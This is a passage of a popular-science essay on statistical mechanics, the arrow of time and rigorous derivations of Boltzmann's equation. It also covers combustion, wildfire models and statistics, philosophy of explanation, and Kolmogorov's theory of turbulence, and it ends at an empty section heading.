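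Twenty years after Loschmidt, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo raised a different objection, based on a theorem of Poincaré's. An isolated system confined to a finite region will, from almost any starting state, eventually return as close as one likes to that state. The air must therefore return to the left half, and its entropy must fall. Boltzmann accepted this but replied that the wait is too long to matter. Ten molecules in a box 10 centimetres wide would all be in the left half about one-thousandth of the time, and they would gather there several times a second. A hundred molecules would take hundreds of millions of times the present age of the universe to do so. For the litre of air, the waiting time in nanoseconds or years has about 7.5 × 10²¹ digits.

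According to these replies, entropy is overwhelmingly likely to grow. But they leave a harder problem, because the counting argument applies equally well to the past. Suppose that at noon a gas is halfway through spreading across a box. Most microstates that fit this description lead to a more even spread a second later. Because the laws are reversible, most of them also come from a more even spread a second earlier. Counting alone would therefore imply that the gas had been more evenly spread before noon and had then become more concentrated, when in fact it had been held behind a partition that someone had just opened.

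The usual solution is to add an assumption about the starting state. The gas had low entropy because a person pumped it into one half, the person had low entropy because of food, and the food grew in sunlight. This chain leads back to a very low-entropy state of the early universe, which the philosopher David Albert named the Past Hypothesis. The philosopher Huw Price argues that such an improbable beginning calls for an explanation. Craig Callender thinks it may not need one, since explanations have to stop somewhere. Either way, the direction of entropy's increase depends on this starting condition, because mechanics alone favours neither direction.

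### Is chaos necessary?

The steadiness of a gas's pressure depends mainly on the number of molecules, as the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin emphasised in the 1940s. Chaos makes it easier to believe that the gas's large-scale behaviour will eventually stop depending on how the gas started.

His argument applies to quantities that are sums over many parts, such as the total of vₓ². By Chebyshev's inequality, the variance calculated above implies that this total differs from its mean by more than a fraction ε in at most 2/(Nε²) of the microstates. For the litre of air and a deviation of one part in a million, that is fewer than one microstate in ten billion. Because the motion preserves volume, this share of microstates is the same at every moment, so a randomly chosen gas will spend, on average, less than a ten-billionth of its history with a deviation that large. The argument does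 not require the motion to be chaotic.

Khinchin's argument has two limitations. It assumes that the energy is a sum of separate contributions from each molecule, which neglects the forces between them. It also describes a randomly chosen microstate, whereas a gas behind a partition is in an extremely unusual one, and it gives no estimate of how long that unusual state will last.

The first well-known evidence that this could be a serious gap came from a simulation at Los Alamos, which Mary Tsingou programmed on the MANIAC computer. In a 1955 report, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam described the simulation, which modelled a chain of up to 64 masses joined by springs. With ordinary springs, a chain's motion is a combination of simple wave patterns called modes, and each mode keeps its energy forever. The team let the modes exchange energy by adding a small term to the force, so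 that a spring stretched by Δ pulled in proportion to Δ + αΔ². They put all the energy into the mode with the longest wavelength and expected it to spread gradually until every mode had an equal share, as standard statistical theory predicts.

At first the energy spread to a few other long waves, but it hardly reached the shorter ones, and later nearly all of it returned to the mode where it had started. The chain had many parts that interacted nonlinearly, yet it did not equilibrate during the simulation.

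Later work explained much of this behaviour. The chain is close to one that the physicist Morikazu Toda studied, which has as many conserved quantities as masses, and these keep the energy from spreading freely. At higher energies the motion becomes strongly chaotic and the energy spreads quickly, but at low energies the spreading can take an enormously long time. This is consistent with Khinchin's argument, because a chain with all its energy in one mode is a very rare microstate.

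If gas molecules passed straight through each other, a gas released from the left half of a box would still spread out evenly, without any chaos, because fast molecules would get ahead of slow ones and their positions would soon mix. But no molecule would change its speed, so a gas made of half fast and half slow molecules would stay that way. The molecules must collide to reach the usual spread of speeds, and in a gas of hard balls these collisions also produce chaos. In McKenzie's cylinder, the chaos helps explain why the air settles so quickly after a push, while the large number of molecules explains why its pressure hardly fluctuates afterwards. Strevens's microconstancy argument is about the settling, and treats collisions like spins of the wheel.

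### What mathematicians have proved

At the start of the twentieth century, the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a rigorous derivation of the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms, as part of the sixth problem on his list of open problems. The standard approach is to derive Boltzmann's equation from Newton's laws, and then the equations of fluids from Boltzmann's equation.

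Boltzmann's equation describes f(t, x, v), the density at time t of molecules with position x and velocity v:

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = gain − loss.

The left-hand side accounts for free flight. The gain term counts collisions that give a molecule velocity v, and the loss term counts collisions that change a molecule's velocity from v. Calculating either term requires knowing how often pairs of molecules meet, but the equation for pairs involves triples, the equation for triples involves groups of four, and so on, so f alone does not give a closed description. Boltzmann closed the description by assuming that molecules are independent, which allowed him to replace the density of pairs with the product of two single-molecule densities. A proof has to show that this independence, given at the start, survives the collisions well enough.

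In 1975 Oscar Lanford derived Boltzmann's equation from the mechanics of hard spheres, in the limit of a very thin gas. In this limit, the number of spheres N goes to infinity and their diameter ε shrinks to zero, while Nε² stays fixed. For example, if the spheres become ten times narrower and a hundred times more numerous, each one collides just as often, but together they fill only a tenth as much of the box. Lanford's proof works for only a fraction of the average time before a molecule's first collision, which in ordinary air would be less than 0.15 nanoseconds. Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Texier's *From Newton to Boltzmann* (2012) still had this restriction. Even so, Bodineau and colleagues credit Lanford with showing that reversible mechanics and Boltzmann's irreversible equation do not contradict each other.

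The restriction comes from the method, which writes the solution as a series in powers of time. Bodineau and colleagues compare this, with some exaggeration, to solving df/dt = f². If f starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In a real gas, losses offset gains and prevent this, but Lanford's estimates do not use the cancellation.

In *Long time derivation of Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2024) removed the time restriction for a gas in unlimited space. Their result holds as long as Boltzmann's equation has a suitably smooth solution, which may be many times the interval between collisions. In the thin-gas limit, for almost every random start, the fraction of spheres in any given range of positions and velocities matches the equation's prediction. This proves typicality for one model gas and includes the dynamics, which counting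 alone leaves out.

The main threat to independence is a re-collision, when two spheres that have already met, directly or through others, meet again. In *On particles and waves*, Kenig (2026) describes how the three mathematicians divided time into short layers in their proof and tracked the remaining correlations from one layer to the next. He explains that a proof that carries forward only a limit on the total size of the correlations is impossible, because Newton's laws are reversible and Boltzmann's equation is not. The mathematicians therefore used diagrams to record which collisions had produced each correlation.

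Each re-collision multiplies the number of possible diagrams by some power of the logarithm of 1/ε. But it also multiplies each diagram's probability by a small positive power of ε, since two tiny spheres must be aimed very precisely to meet again. As ε shrinks, the drop in probability outweighs the growth in the number of diagrams. Most of the work was in proving that every re-collision lowers the probability, even when one re-collision can set off several more.

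The theorem derives an arrow of time from mechanics only by assuming that the spheres are almost independent at the start, while allowing correlations to build up afterwards. If the same reasoning is applied backwards from the start, entropy rises in that direction too, as in the puzzle about the gas at noon.

In *Hilbert's sixth problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) extended the proof to a periodic box, where a sphere that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. This is harder because the spheres keep colliding in a box, whereas in unlimited space they eventually fly apart. Deng, Hani and Ma then let the collision rate increase without limit and combined their result with earlier work that derived fluid equations from Boltzmann's equation. They obtained the compressible Euler equations, for fluids without friction, and the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations,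 which include friction and heat flow.

The theorem holds only if the molecules are hard spheres, the gas is extremely thin, the starting positions and velocities are random and nearly independent, and the fluid equations already have a smooth solution. Bodineau and colleagues point out that shock waves violate the last condition, and that the problem remains open for molecules whose forces have unlimited range. The collision rate must also grow no faster than roughly the logarithm of the logarithm of 1/ε. For spheres the size of air molecules in a box 10 centimetres wide, that double logarithm is about 3, but a real air molecule would collide over a million times while travelling 10 centimetres. This comparison is loose because the theorem concerns a limit, but it shows how far the proof is from a numerical guarantee for a jar of air.

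*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) argues that the result describes a rescaled gas and not a true fluid, so Hilbert's problem is still open in general. The objection is fair for water and other dense fluids. Bodineau and colleagues likewise say that the direct route from particles to fluids at ordinary densities is far from understood, and that full proofs exist only for models with added randomness. But Deng and colleagues claimed to have solved only the part of the problem that goes through Boltzmann's equation, which was always about thin gases.

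Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work. Kenig's reference list, from August of that year, lists the 2024 paper as forthcoming in *Annals of Mathematics* and the 2025 paper as a preprint. The derivation of Boltzmann's equation in open space has therefore had more formal scrutiny than the extension to a box and to fluids.

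## Fire

Unlike a sealed gas, a candle flame never settles into equilibrium, because it lasts only while fuel and air flow into it. Every molecule in the flame leaves within a fraction of a second, yet the candle can burn for hours at a nearly constant rate.

### A candle, step by step

Candle wax consists mostly of long chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. Only its vapour burns, so a lit candle has to keep turning solid wax into gas:

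1. Heat from the flame melts the wax around the wick, at about 60°C.
2. The liquid wax climbs the wick, as water climbs a paper towel.
3. Near the top of the wick, the wax reaches several hundred degrees and vaporises.
4. There is little oxygen close to the wick, so the heat breaks the long molecules into fragments before they can burn. Some fragments join up into grains of soot.
5. Fragments drifting outwards meet oxygen drifting inwards, and they react in a thin layer to form mostly carbon dioxide and water.
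6. The hot soot glows yellow, and most of it burns away at the edge of the flame.
7. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air at the base, while some of the heat returns to the wick and melts more wax.

A household candle burns about 0.1 grams of wax a minute. Each gram releases about 43 kilojoules, so the candle gives off about 70 watts of heat. Melting and vaporising a gram takes a little over one kilojoule, so the flame can sustain itself by returning about 3 per cent of its heat to the wax.

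Nobody can forecast the exact outline of a candle flame, because even a slight draught bends it. The order of the reactions is also unpredictable, because about 3 × 10¹⁸ wax molecules break up and burn every second, and each can do so by many routes.

The temperature is much easier to predict, because the energy released depends only on the starting materials and the products, whatever route the reactions take. Burning a kilogram of methane, a simpler fuel than wax, takes about 17 kilograms of air and releases about 50,000 kilojoules. Warming the 18 kilograms of products by one degree takes about 25 kilojoules, so the temperature should rise by about 2,000 degrees. The physicist Clavin gives the same figure as typical in a lecture on combustion. Real flames are cooler because they lose heat. The methane flames measured in the German Aerospace Center's *Flat premixed laminar CH4/air flames*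 didn't reach their calculated temperatures because they warmed the burner. The hottest part of a candle flame reaches only about 1,400°C, partly because the soot radiates heat away.

The burning rate is steady because the reactions are so fast that fuel burns almost as soon as it meets oxygen. Xia and Zhang (2018) explain in *A vortex-dynamical scaling theory for flickering buoyant diffusion flames* that flow and diffusion control flames of this kind, and that chemistry matters much less unless the flame is close to going out. The candle's rate therefore depends mainly on how much vapour the wick supplies. Many wicks curl over as they burn, so the tip reaches the hot edge of the flame and burns off, which keeps the wick's length roughly constant.

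Removing the fuel, the oxygen or the heat puts a candle out. In a closed jar, it goes out when the oxygen falls from 21 per cent of the air to about 16 per cent.

### The speed of a premixed flame

In a Bunsen burner, the fuel and air mix before they burn. A flame travels into the unburnt mixture at a definite speed, S. One can estimate S from the thermal diffusivity, α, which measures how quickly heat spreads through the gas, and the reaction time, τ, which is how long the hot gas takes to burn. The flame has thickness δ.

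1. Gas crosses the flame in a time δ/S, and it has to burn in that time. So δ/S ≈ τ, or δ ≈ Sτ.
2. Heat diffuses across a layer of thickness δ at a speed of about α/δ. The flame keeps its shape if heat spreads forwards as fast as fresh gas arrives. So α/δ ≈ S, or δ ≈ α/S.
3. Equating the two thicknesses gives Sτ ≈ α/S, so

S ≈ √(α/τ), and δ ≈ √(ατ).

Bai's lecture slides, *Laminar Premixed Flames*, trace the theory back to work by Ernest-François Mallard and Henry Le Chatelier in the 1870s and 1880s. Turbulence complicates the theory by wrinkling the flame and mixing heat faster. *The thick flame asymptotic limit and Damköhler's hypothesis* reports serious reservations about whether the same formulas still work with a larger effective diffusivity.

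Reference data from Stanford give a measured flame speed of 0.36 metres per second, with an uncertainty of 0.017, for methane at room temperature and ordinary pressure, mixed with just enough air to burn it. *An experimental study* notes that speeds measured from expanding spherical flames are consistently lower than other measurements, by at least 0.017 metres per second.

The diffusivity of cold air is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second, so a flame speed of 0.36 metres per second implies a reaction time of about 0.17 milliseconds and a thickness of 0.06 millimetres. A real flame is several times thicker because heat spreads faster through hot gas. This calculation starts from the measured speed, whereas predicting the speed would require knowing the reaction time, τ, in advance, and τ depends enormously on temperature. According to Clavin, the mixture hardly reacts below 500 kelvin,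 while at 2,500 kelvin the reaction time is about a microsecond. Putting a microsecond into the formula gives almost 5 metres per second, which is 13 times too fast.

The formula is more useful for comparisons. A mixture that takes four times as long to react should burn half as fast. With only 70 per cent as much methane in the air, Stanford's measured speed falls to 0.156 metres per second, which implies a reaction time about five times longer.

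Chemists who want to calculate the speed itself use a detailed mechanism, which lists the reactions and their rates at every temperature. The best known for methane is probably GRI-Mech 3.0, which has 53 chemical species and 325 reactions, according to CERFACS, a French centre for scientific computing. The overall equation for burning methane, CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O, has only four substances.

The developers of these mechanisms adjust uncertain reaction rates to match measured flames, so the mechanisms are not derived purely from the parts. Stanford's model gave a flame speed of 0.333 metres per second for the standard mixture before adjustment and 0.344 afterwards, and its own uncertainty fell from 0.030 to 0.008. For the leaner mixture, the adjusted model still gave 0.180, well above the measured 0.156.

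The detail an engineer needs depends on the question. CERFACS also lists a mechanism with two overall steps, which can be enough to model how a flame spreads. Calculating how much nitrogen oxide the flame produces requires a more detailed mechanism, such as GRI-Mech.

### Why pool fires puff

The flame above a burning pool of fuel swells and pinches off in a regular rhythm. For a pool of diameter D metres, the frequency in hertz is about

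f ≈ 1.5/√D.

A pool one metre across puffs about three times every two seconds, and one 10 centimetres across puffs almost five times a second. It looks as though the fire keeps going out and relighting, but Xia and Zhang explain the rhythm by the flow of the gas:

1. Hot gas rises past the still air around it, and the boundary between them rolls up into a ring-shaped vortex, like a smoke ring.
2. The total spin in the ring grows at a rate proportional to gh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height the ring has reached. The ring rises at a speed proportional to √(gD), so after time t its height is proportional to √(gD)·t and its spin to g·√(gD)·t².
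3. A ring can hold only a limited amount of spin, proportional to D·√(gD). It then breaks away, taking the top of the flame with it, and a new ring starts to form.
4. Equating the two amounts of spin gives t² ∝ D/g, so the frequency is proportional to √(g/D).

Xia and Zhang found that f = 0.48√(g/D), or 1.5/√D under normal gravity, fitted a large set of published measurements. It also fitted flames at between half and six times normal gravity, which is a good test of the theory. But the theory doesn't predict the 0.48, because it contains an unknown constant for how fast the ring rises. In *A review of research and experimental study on the pulsation of buoyant diffusion flames* (1996), Malalasekera, Versteeg and Gilchrist preferred 1.68/√D, which is 12 per cent higher.

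In *Experiments on the periodic instability of buoyant plumes and pool fires* (1993), Cetegen and Ahmed released helium from sources 0.3 and 1.1 metres wide. Helium does not burn, but the plumes puffed at frequencies similar to those of flames, and the frequency depended on source diameter in the same way. Burning seems to affect the puffing frequency mainly by making the gas less dense.

The rule fails for small pools. *On the critical conditions for pool-fire puffing* shows that a pool of a given fuel must exceed a critical diameter before its flame puffs. A single candle in still air is usually too small to puff, and its flicker comes from draughts.

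### Woodward and conditional irrelevance

The helium experiment tested whether the puffing would continue without burning if the buoyancy remained. Experiments of this kind are central to the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. Roughly, he holds that X causes Y if some intervention that changes X would also change Y. A good explanation shows this dependence, so that people can work out what would have happened under different conditions.

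Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) refines the idea behind Yablo's reply to Kim, which is that the best choice of cause is whatever made the difference. If a pigeon that pecks at red targets pecks at a scarlet one, the target being red is a better choice of cause than it being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too.

Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance extends this to cases with very many small-scale variables. Let E be whether a candle burns, let X be its supply of fuel, oxygen and heat, and let Y be the position and velocity of every molecule. Then Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if three things are true:

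- Some interventions on X change E.
- Some interventions on Y change E.
- With X held fixed, no intervention on Y changes E.

Rearranging the molecules leaves the candle burning as long as the supply of fuel, oxygen and heat doesn't change. The molecules still matter, since moving every oxygen molecule out of the room would put the candle out, because it would remove the oxygen supply.

The last condition covers every arrangement of the molecules, so real systems rarely meet it exactly. By a freak coincidence, the oxygen molecules could all miss the wick for a few seconds. Woodward allows for "almost irrelevance", in which the details matter only in rare cases or only outside some range of conditions. He gives a gas as an example, for much the same reason as in Boltzmann's counting argument.

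Conditional irrelevance also depends on which effect is being explained. The supply of fuel, oxygen and heat determines whether the candle burns, but not the outline of its flame. Closure is a different requirement: the current values of a set of variables must be enough to predict their future values.

Fuel, oxygen and heat are not quite enough to predict whether something will burn. The shape of the fuel also matters, since a match lights wood shavings but not a log. Halon, a gas containing bromine, can put out a flame when it makes up only about 5 per cent of the air. Most of the oxygen is still there, but the bromine removes reactive fragments, such as single hydrogen atoms, that keep the reactions going. One chemical detail therefore still matters when the three usual variables are fixed, so firefighters add the chain of reactions to their list. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on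 Woodward's idea, similarly allows a large-scale explanation to be independent of some small-scale details but not others.

The philosophers Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake argued that, on Woodward's account, a complete explanation from fundamental physics would always be better than a large-scale one, because it would answer every question about how things could have gone. Woodward replies that an explanation has to be one that somebody can produce. In the 1950s, Richard Feynman said that he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons and knew that an explanation must exist.

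Large-scale explanations work because of how the world is, although critics could call them a mere convenience for people who can't calculate very well. Wanting a simple explanation doesn't guarantee that there is one. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who imagined a world of "model chaos", where an engineer would have to model quarks to understand a bulldozer. Our world is mostly not like that. Where the details don't matter, Woodward claims only that the large-scale explanation is no worse than the detailed one, which seems right. His account leaves the reasons they don't matter to physics. For a candle, those reasons include conservation of energy and the speed of the reactions.

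### Phlogiston

A large-scale theory can get many of these dependencies right and still be wrong about what is burning. In the early eighteenth century, the German chemist Georg Stahl developed the theory that all flammable materials contain a substance called phlogiston, which they release into the air when they burn.

The theory connected a surprising range of facts. It held that charcoal leaves little ash because it is almost all phlogiston, and that a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can hold only so much phlogiston. In this account, heating a metal ore with charcoal produces metal because phlogiston passes from the charcoal into the ore, so a smelter who believed the theory would have known to heat the two together. Rusting is slow burning, in which the metal loses its phlogiston again.

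Metals get heavier when they turn to powder in a fire, although phlogiston theory held that they were losing something. In 1774, Antoine Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed flask and found that the total weight did not change. When he opened the flask, air rushed in, and the added air weighed about as much as the metal had gained. The tin had taken a gas from the air, and Lavoisier later named that gas oxygen. Some defenders of phlogiston suggested that it had negative weight, but this saved the theory only by giving up most of its content.

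Stahl's followers thought that a burning substance gave off phlogiston, while Lavoisier thought that it took up oxygen. Both theories imply that a covered candle will go out, so chemists could not decide between them by watching candles. Phlogiston theory worked as a summary of what burns and what stops it, but it failed when chemists also asked about weight. A theory's success with one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that its variables refer to anything real.

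### How wildfires spread

In 1972, Richard Rothermel of the US Forest Service published a model of how fast a fire moves through grass, shrubs or fallen leaves. Like the formula for flame speed, it balances the heat that a fire sends forward against the heat that the next fuel needs in order to ignite:

R = I·ξ·(1 + φ_w + φ_s)/(ρ·ε·Q).

Here R is the speed of the fire, I is the heat each square metre of the burning zone releases per second, and ξ is the share of that heat that reaches unburnt fuel. The terms φ_w and φ_s add the effects of wind and slope. In the denominator, ρ is the density of the fuel bed, ε is the fraction of the fuel that must heat up, and Q is the heat needed to ignite a kilogram of fuel.

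Suppose that 20 kilowatts per square metre reach the unburnt fuel on flat ground in still air, and that each cubic metre holds a kilogram of fine fuel, all of which must heat up. With 5 per cent moisture, Q is about 710 kilojoules per kilogram in Rothermel's formula, and the fire advances at 20/710 metres per second, or 1.7 metres a minute. At 15 per cent moisture, Q rises to about 970 and the speed drops to 1.2 metres a minute. Damp fuel also burns with weaker flames, which would slow the fire further. A wind factor of 9 would multiply either speed by ten.

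American fire managers still use software built around this model. The model needs no information about individual leaves, but it treats the fuel as uniform and the fire as moving steadily. *Embracing Complexity to Advance the Science of Wildland Fire Behavior* (Yedinak, Strand and colleagues, 2018) argues that research has concentrated too much on steady fires, and that this approach does not cover newer questions. For instance, a fire that creates its own wind changes one of the model's inputs as it burns.

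### The sizes of wildfires

*Forest fires* (Malamud, Morein and Turcotte, 1998) reported that fire sizes follow a power law over many orders of magnitude. The number of fires per unit of area burned, N(A), falls as A^(−α), where A is fire size and α is a constant. The paper proposed that even foresters who can't predict the next fire could therefore use the frequency of small and medium fires to estimate the risk of large ones, much as seismologists do for earthquakes.

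They compared the records with a simple model. A computer plants trees at random on a grid and occasionally drops a match. If the match hits a tree, that tree burns along with every tree connected to it through neighbours. The model leaves out wind, hills and weather, but Turcotte (2001), in *Self-organized criticality*, reports that its smaller fires follow a power law, with α between 1.0 and 1.2. Without matches, clusters of trees follow a power law only at one critical density, when a single cluster first spans the grid. The fires seem to keep the forest near such a state without anyone setting the density, which physicists call self-organised criticality. Turcotte acknowledges that the term still lacks a satisfactory definition.

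The match between the records and the model is weaker evidence than it looks, since many different processes produce approximate power laws. In the published graphs, small, medium and large fires also fit lines of different slopes. Ricotta (2001) describes the power laws as specific to each landscape, which suggests that climate, vegetation and people affect the exponent. Turcotte, Malamud and colleagues (2002), in *Self-organization, the cascade model, and natural hazards*, state the claim more cautiously, as a good approximation under a wide variety of conditions.

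A bend in the line strongly affects estimates of the risk of large fires. For every fire of 1,000 to 10,000 hectares, there should be four of 1 to 10 hectares if α is 1.2, and sixteen if α is 1.4. The total area burned is even harder to estimate. If α is 1.2, each tenfold step up in size accounts for about six times as much burned land as the step below, so the total depends mainly on where the power law ends, which can't be estimated from small fires.

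*Chaotic Dynamics of Forest Fires* goes further and concludes, from another grid model, that even the long-run statistics of fires are unpredictable. It argues that if a simple model is chaotic, adding realistic details can't make it predictable. This doesn't follow, because a realistic detail such as friction can remove chaos. Even a chaotic system can have very steady averages, as a gas does.

### Chaos along the fire line

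In her doctoral thesis, *Modeling Fire Behavior*, McDanold (2024) looked for chaos in FIRETEC, a much more realistic model that calculates the burning and the movement of the air together. She took 3,900 series of measurements from a simulated low-intensity fire and applied the 0–1 test for chaos. The test turns each series into a walk on a plane, in which each value sets the length of a step and the direction turns by a fixed angle between steps. The walk stays within a limited area if the series is regular, which gives a score near 0, and wanders off as if at random if the series is chaotic, which gives a score near 1. Random noise also scores near 1, so McDanold also used an artificial neural network to separate random series from deterministic ones.

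In 2026, she and her colleagues published an analysis of more than 2,000 series. According to the American Institute of Physics summary *Chaos theory helps predict wildfire behavior in highly variable environmental conditions* (2026), vertical winds and the heat carried by moving air were highly chaotic, but the horizontal path of the wind was relatively stable. Temperature was chaotic in the burning zone but steadier ahead of it, where the fire was drawing air in.

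If this holds for real fires, forecasters might be able to predict the wind ahead of a fire more accurately than the flames themselves. But the evidence comes from a simulation, and the team still plans to test other configurations. The 0–1 test only detects chaos and doesn't give a Lyapunov exponent, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how many seconds or minutes ahead a prediction would remain useful.

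### Embers, ignition and blow-ups

A fire can start or go out abruptly even without chaos. A spark heats a small pocket of gas, which loses heat to its surroundings while the reactions inside it release more. If the pocket is much smaller than the thickness of a flame, it cools before the flame can establish itself. A slightly larger pocket can grow into a forest fire. Extinction has a similar threshold, where a small extra loss of heat stops the reactions. The details of the spark hardly matter except near these thresholds, where they decide the outcome.

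Slow fires can also turn into fast, violent ones, which firefighters call blow-ups. *Chaotic Attractors in Wildland Fire Behavior* treats blow-ups as a sign of chaos, though a threshold could also produce them. Pacific Standard's *Searching for Signs That a Fire Is About Blow Up* describes an experiment in which the chemists Jerome Fox and George Whitesides burned strips of flash paper, which can burn slowly or quickly. They tested whether a flame takes longer to recover from a disturbance when it is close to switching from slow to fast burning, since this could serve as a warning. Their results suggested that it does, but a strip of paper burning in a laboratory is much simpler than a wildfire.

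Wind-borne embers make a fire's spread harder to predict, because they can carry it across a river or a road that would otherwise have stopped it. If 10,000 embers land in a dry valley and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire, the expected number of fires is one, but there is a 37 per cent chance of none and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The insurer could rely on an average of 1,000 deaths because the typical deviation of 31 made little difference. Here the typical deviation is as large as the average, and a single fire can burn the whole valley.

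Residents can still improve their odds by clearing away dead leaves. If this halves each ember's chance of starting a fire, the valley's chance of escaping rises from 37 to 61 per cent.

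## Turbulent flow

The wind that carries embers ahead of a wildfire is turbulent, meaning it contains swirling motions, or eddies, of many sizes. Nobody can predict where a particular gust will be in an hour. But large and small eddies share the wind's energy in nearly fixed proportions, and these proportions are much the same in a river or a wind tunnel.

### The equations of a moving fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe a fluid by its velocity and pressure at every point and leave out the molecules. Kovac (2026), in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, quotes the engineer Justin Beroz, who calls them "essentially Newton's second law, applied to a little fluid parcel". Pressure pushes the parcel from high pressure towards low. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, drags it towards the speed of its neighbours. Outside forces such as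 gravity may also act on it. For a fluid of constant density,

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p/ρ + ν∇²u + f,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density, ν the kinematic viscosity and f the outside force per kilogram. A further equation requires as much fluid to enter any small region as leaves it.

The term (u·∇)u is there because a moving fluid carries its own velocity along with it. This lets eddies stretch and distort one another, while viscosity smooths their motion away. The Reynolds number compares the two effects:

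Re = UL/ν,

where U is the typical speed of the largest eddies and L is their size. Stirring a cup of water at 10 centimetres a second gives a Reynolds number of about 5,000, and the water swirls irregularly. In honey the number is below 1, and the motion dies away almost as soon as the spoon stops. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, use typical values for the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. Eddies a kilometre wide, moving at 3.4 metres per second, have a Reynolds number of about 230 million.

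### The energy cascade

In 1922 the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described turbulence as a cascade. Stirring creates large eddies, which break up into smaller and smaller ones. Viscosity hardly affects the large eddies, but it turns the motion of the smallest ones into heat.

An eddy of size L and speed U has a kinetic energy of about U² per kilogram, ignoring factors such as ½. It breaks up in roughly one turnover time, L/U, which is how long the fluid takes to travel the eddy's width. Each kilogram therefore passes energy to smaller eddies at a rate of about

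ε ≈ U²/(L/U) = U³/L.

For the kilometre-wide eddies, this is 0.04 watts per kilogram.

Viscosity does not appear in this formula, although it produces all the heat. If the fluid were half as viscous, the eddies would break up into slightly smaller ones before friction stopped them, and the steeper differences in speed between these smaller eddies would make up for the weaker friction. Bandak and colleagues credit the formula to G. I. Taylor, who proposed it in 1935, and cite experiments on flow past grids and cylinders in which dissipation does not vanish as the Reynolds number grows.

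### Kolmogorov's spectrum

In 1941 the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov worked out how energy should divide among eddies of different sizes. His student Alexander Obukhov expressed the result in the form physicists now use most often, a spectrum E(k) that gives the energy at each wavenumber k. An eddy of size ℓ has a wavenumber of about 2π/ℓ, so small eddies have large wavenumbers. The area under E(k) between two wavenumbers is the energy per kilogram in eddies of the corresponding sizes.

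The argument needs four assumptions:

- The Reynolds number is very large, so the largest and smallest eddies differ enormously in size.
- After many break-ups, small eddies keep no trace of the shape or direction of the large ones, and their statistics are the same everywhere and in every direction.
- Between the two extremes of size, in what physicists call the inertial range, neither L nor ν affects the statistics, which depend only on the size of the eddies and the rate of energy transfer.
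- The average rate, ε, is enough, even if the actual rate varies from place to place.

E(k) can then depend only on ε and k. If it has the form E(k) = C εᵃ kᵇ, where C is a pure number, the units on both sides must match. E(k) is in m³/s², ε is in m²/s³ and k is in 1/m.

1. Matching the seconds gives 3a = 2, so a = 2/3.
2. Matching the metres gives 2a − b = 3, so b = −5/3.

The spectrum is therefore

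E(k) = C ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3).

The value of C, about 1.5, comes from experiments because comparing units cannot determine it. The formula implies that E(k) falls by a factor of about 46 when the wavenumber rises tenfold. Doubling the speed of the largest eddies multiplies ε by eight and therefore multiplies the energy at every wavenumber in the inertial range by four.

By the same reasoning, an eddy of size ℓ has a speed of about (εℓ)^(1/3) and a turnover time of about

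τ = ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3).

Small eddies turn over faster, although the fluid in them moves more slowly. The cascade ends when an eddy's own Reynolds number, its speed times its size divided by ν, falls to about 1. Setting (εη)^(1/3)·η/ν = 1 gives the size of the smallest eddies:

η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4).

For air, ν is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s. If ε is 0.01 m²/s³, η is about 0.8 millimetres. This is only a rough scale, because viscosity noticeably weakens eddies tens of times larger.

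The smallest eddies are still about 10,000 times wider than the 70 nanometres that an air molecule travels between collisions, so equations that ignore molecules describe them well. But solving those equations in full takes a huge amount of computation. In the atmospheric example used by Bandak and colleagues, the largest eddies are almost two million times wider than η, so a grid fine enough to show every eddy would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ points. Kolmogorov's formula gives the energy at any size in the inertial range from ε alone.

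### Measuring the spectrum

A single probe can measure the spectrum because the mean flow carries eddies past it. If the eddies change little as they pass, a record of speed over time also shows how speed varies over distance. In 1962 Harold Grant, Robert Stewart and A. Moilliet published measurements from a tidal channel on Canada's west coast, where the Reynolds number was around 10⁸. The spectrum closely followed the −5/3 law over a range of eddy sizes spanning a factor of about a thousand.

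Experimenters have since found similar spectra in jets, wakes and wind tunnels. When they measure lengths in units of η and scale the energy to match, the curves for small eddies in very different flows nearly coincide. This universality holds across fluids with different molecules, such as air and water. More unusually, it also holds across flows whose large eddies differ.

A straight line on a graph doesn't prove that the cascade produced it, as the records of wildfire sizes showed. In 1941, Kolmogorov derived another result that gives a more direct test of the cascade.

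### The four-fifths law

Take two points a distance r apart, and let δu be the difference between the fluid's velocities at those points, measured along the line that joins them. It is positive if the fluid at the two points is moving apart and negative if it is coming together. Kolmogorov showed that

⟨(δu)³⟩ = −(4/5) ε r,

where the angle brackets mean an average over many pairs of points. If ε is 0.01 m²/s³ and the points are 10 centimetres apart, the average cube is −0.0008 m³/s³, which is the cube of about −9 centimetres per second.

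The minus sign reflects the direction of the cascade. If every velocity were reversed, δu would change sign everywhere and the average cube would be positive. Energy would then flow from small eddies to large ones.

The law has no adjustable constant. Kolmogorov derived it from the Navier–Stokes equations, but he had to assume that the flow's statistics are the same in all places and directions, and that ε does not vanish as viscosity becomes very small. Measured values approach four-fifths as the Reynolds number rises, though slowly in some flows.

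The four-fifths law does not imply the −5/3 spectrum. The law fixes only the average of (δu)³, while the spectrum depends on the average of (δu)², which can differ between flows with the same average cube.

### Why the details are lost in a finite time

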